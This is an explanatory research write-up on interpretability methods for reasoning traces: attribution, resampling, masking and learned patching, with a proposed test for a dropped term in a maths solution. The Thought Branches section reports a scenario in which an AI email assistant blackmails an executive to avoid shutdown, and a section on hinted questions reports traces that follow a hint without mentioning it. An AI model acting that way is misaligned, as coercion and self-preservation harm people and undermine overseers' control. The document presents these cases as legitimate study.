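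On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better of two versions of the masking method. On logic puzzles it led by at most 4%, and with one model it scored slightly lower. Asking language models to rank the earlier sentences achieved at best 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score on GSM8K, which is a reason for caution about tools that infer dependencies from the text alone. A shortcut that masks attention in a single layer reached about a third to a half of AttriCoT's score.

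The comparison with masking favours AttriCoT because the test uses the same deletions and log-probabilities as the method. If the test deletes only one sentence, AttriCoT's first choice is the best possible by construction. A more independent test would check whether AttriCoT's scores predict how the answer changes when the model writes new text.

Like a masking test, AttriCoT can miss a term that appears twice, such as +36sinθ, if it removes only one copy. Wei and colleagues tried adding runs that delete two random sentences, but this barely improved the scores. With 160 sentences there are 12,720 pairs, so 160 random pair deletions have about a 1% chance of including the one pair that matters. Even if they included it, a linear model couldn't represent the fact that either copy is enough.

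For a dropped term, researchers would also have to score the correct line, because AttriCoT explains only the line that the model wrote.

The method also shows that the question's influence starts high, declines, and typically rises again between the middle of the output and about four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that models return to the question to verify an answer, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, low influence from the question in the middle of a trace may be normal.

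### Hand-written edits and natural alternatives

When researchers edit a trace by hand, they may insert a sentence that the model would never have written there. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue for sampling replacements from the model instead. Their main test is a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts, and measured how often the model still chose blackmail.

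Hand-written sentences and sentences copied from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. But the two groups also differed somewhat in meaning. A natural alternative such as "However, that's speculative" is about the plan just before it, while a stock phrase of doubt could refer to anything.

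The local effects were different in mathematics. The table shows how often the text right after an inserted sentence continued as if the sentence were not there.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail scenario | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at the same point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

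Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Hand edits may therefore be acceptable for studying calculation errors, but an edit isn't realistic just because the model visibly reacts to it. A researcher could restore the sine term naturally by resampling the sine line until the model keeps +36, then continuing from there.

Models often restate an idea after an experimenter removes it from their reasoning. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stops reappearing, and call the number of attempts its *resilience*. They compare the original outcomes with those of traces where the idea never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, while removing plans had a larger effect.

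This comparison would be misleading for the sine term. A correct solution has to use the term, so traces in which it never reappears will nearly all be wrong. Selecting those traces would make any early mention of +36sinθ look decisive, even if the model could easily have derived the term again. The plain resampling score avoids this problem because it doesn't select traces by what happens later.

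Another experiment in *Thought Branches* suggests that some errors have no single point of origin. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the trace. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, so a search for one step where the reasoning went wrong would have failed.

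### How interventions mislead

Masking puts a model in a situation that did not occur in training. For example, the model may process "adding these gives" without being able to attend to anything "these" could refer to. Deleting a sentence leaves a similar gap. A large change in the output may then come from general disruption rather than the loss of a particular fact, so masking an equally long but irrelevant passage is an important control.

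An intervention can also have little effect even when it targets a real cause. *Thought Anchors* reports that knocking out 128 heads, about 7% of the total, did not significantly lower accuracy, whichever heads were chosen. The paper suggests that long traces give the model many chances to compensate. Other heads may perform the same function at the same token, or the model may make a mistake and correct it later. Final accuracy can't distinguish these explanations. Measuring the effect on the next token with the text held fixed rules out later correction, and knocking out several heads together can show whether they substitute for one another.

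Training an intervention can also create the effect that researchers report. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies methods that learn which part of an internal vector to patch. Patching the learned part often changes the output more than patching the whole vector, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the learned part isolates a concept especially well.

A two-dimensional example shows how a part can outdo the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of two runs, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the vector. Patching the whole vector changes the output by about w · Δ. Patching only along a direction d of length 1 changes it by about

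(w · d)(d · Δ)

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.207, because it also moves the vector along the second coordinate. The runs don't differ in that coordinate, and the rest of the patch would have cancelled the movement. If w = (0, 1), the whole patch has no effect, but the halfway direction still gives 0.5. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions.

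Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the final internal vector of 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, across 90 tasks. Copying this whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. A standard learned method, *distributed alignment search*, typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. Most of the excess came from training the method to make the new answer as likely as possible. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical deviation from that effect fell to 3%.

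In six smaller models, the learned patch had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the learned patch changed the output even though the whole patch had no significant positive effect, whether applied there alone or together with another position. Most of these effects were small, but a researcher could still mistake such a location for part of the model's normal route.

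Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of the whole patch at the same place. All their tasks involve predicting a single token after a short text, but the geometry is the same in a reasoning trace. If someone trained a direction that makes the model write "+ 36", its success would show that such a direction exists, but not that the original error occurred because the direction was missing. The same caution applies to trained versions of back-patching.

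### A test for the lost sine term

The cosine sum in the failed AIME trace, where the model kept +24cosθ, can show how much access to a term is normal. A test could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the starting point.** Keep the text fixed up to the last token of "−468" and measure the lead of "+" over "sin" in logits. It may be negative.
2. **Restore access.** For each head, measure how much attention the last token of "300" gave to the copies of +24cosθ during the cosine sum. At "−468", raise the attention to the copies of +36sinθ to the same level wherever it is lower. The attention floor that Xu and colleagues use to protect the question could do this if it applied to the term instead.
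3. **Make an equal change elsewhere.** Give the same extra attention to +24cosθ, and in a separate run to an equally long part of the question. If attending to +24cosθ helps "+" just as much, the model may only be copying a plus sign.
4. **Remove access.** Mask both copies of +36sinθ from all later tokens, and compare this with masking an equally long irrelevant passage.
5. **Change the sign.** Edit both copies to −36sinθ. If the term influences the prediction, "−" should gain on "+". This checks the masking result with more natural input.
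6. **Remove the competition.** Knock out the heads and neurons that most favour "sin", after selecting them on other problems.

A probe for the missing term, trained on other problems, completes the set. The three explanations for the error predict different results:

| Test at "−468" | The term never arrived | It arrived without effect | Something outweighed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the term | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
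| Restore access | "+" gains | Little change | "+" may gain |
| Mask both copies | Little change | Little change | "+" loses ground |
| Change both signs | Little change | Little change | "−" gains on "+" |
| Knock out support for "sin" | No clear preference for "+" over "−" | No clear preference for "+" over "−" | "+" takes the lead |

The masking and sign tests separate the first explanation from the last. Restoring access can't do this alone, because extra attention may also help a term that was already competing. Results could also fall between the columns, for example if the term arrived weakly and something else then outweighed it.

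These tests cover a single prediction. To see whether the change affects the answer, the researcher would restore access at that one position, let the model continue normally 100 times, and count how often it reaches 540. The control from step 3 also needs 100 continuations. When the rates are near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between two groups of this size.

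The reverse experiment tests whether weak attention to a term is enough to cause such an error. The researcher would reduce the model's attention to +24cosθ at the cosine sum, matching the level measured for +36sinθ at "−468". If the model then drops the 24, weak attention is enough to make it lose a term. If it still writes 324cosθ, weak attention alone probably doesn't explain the lost sine term, even if restoring attention brings that term back.
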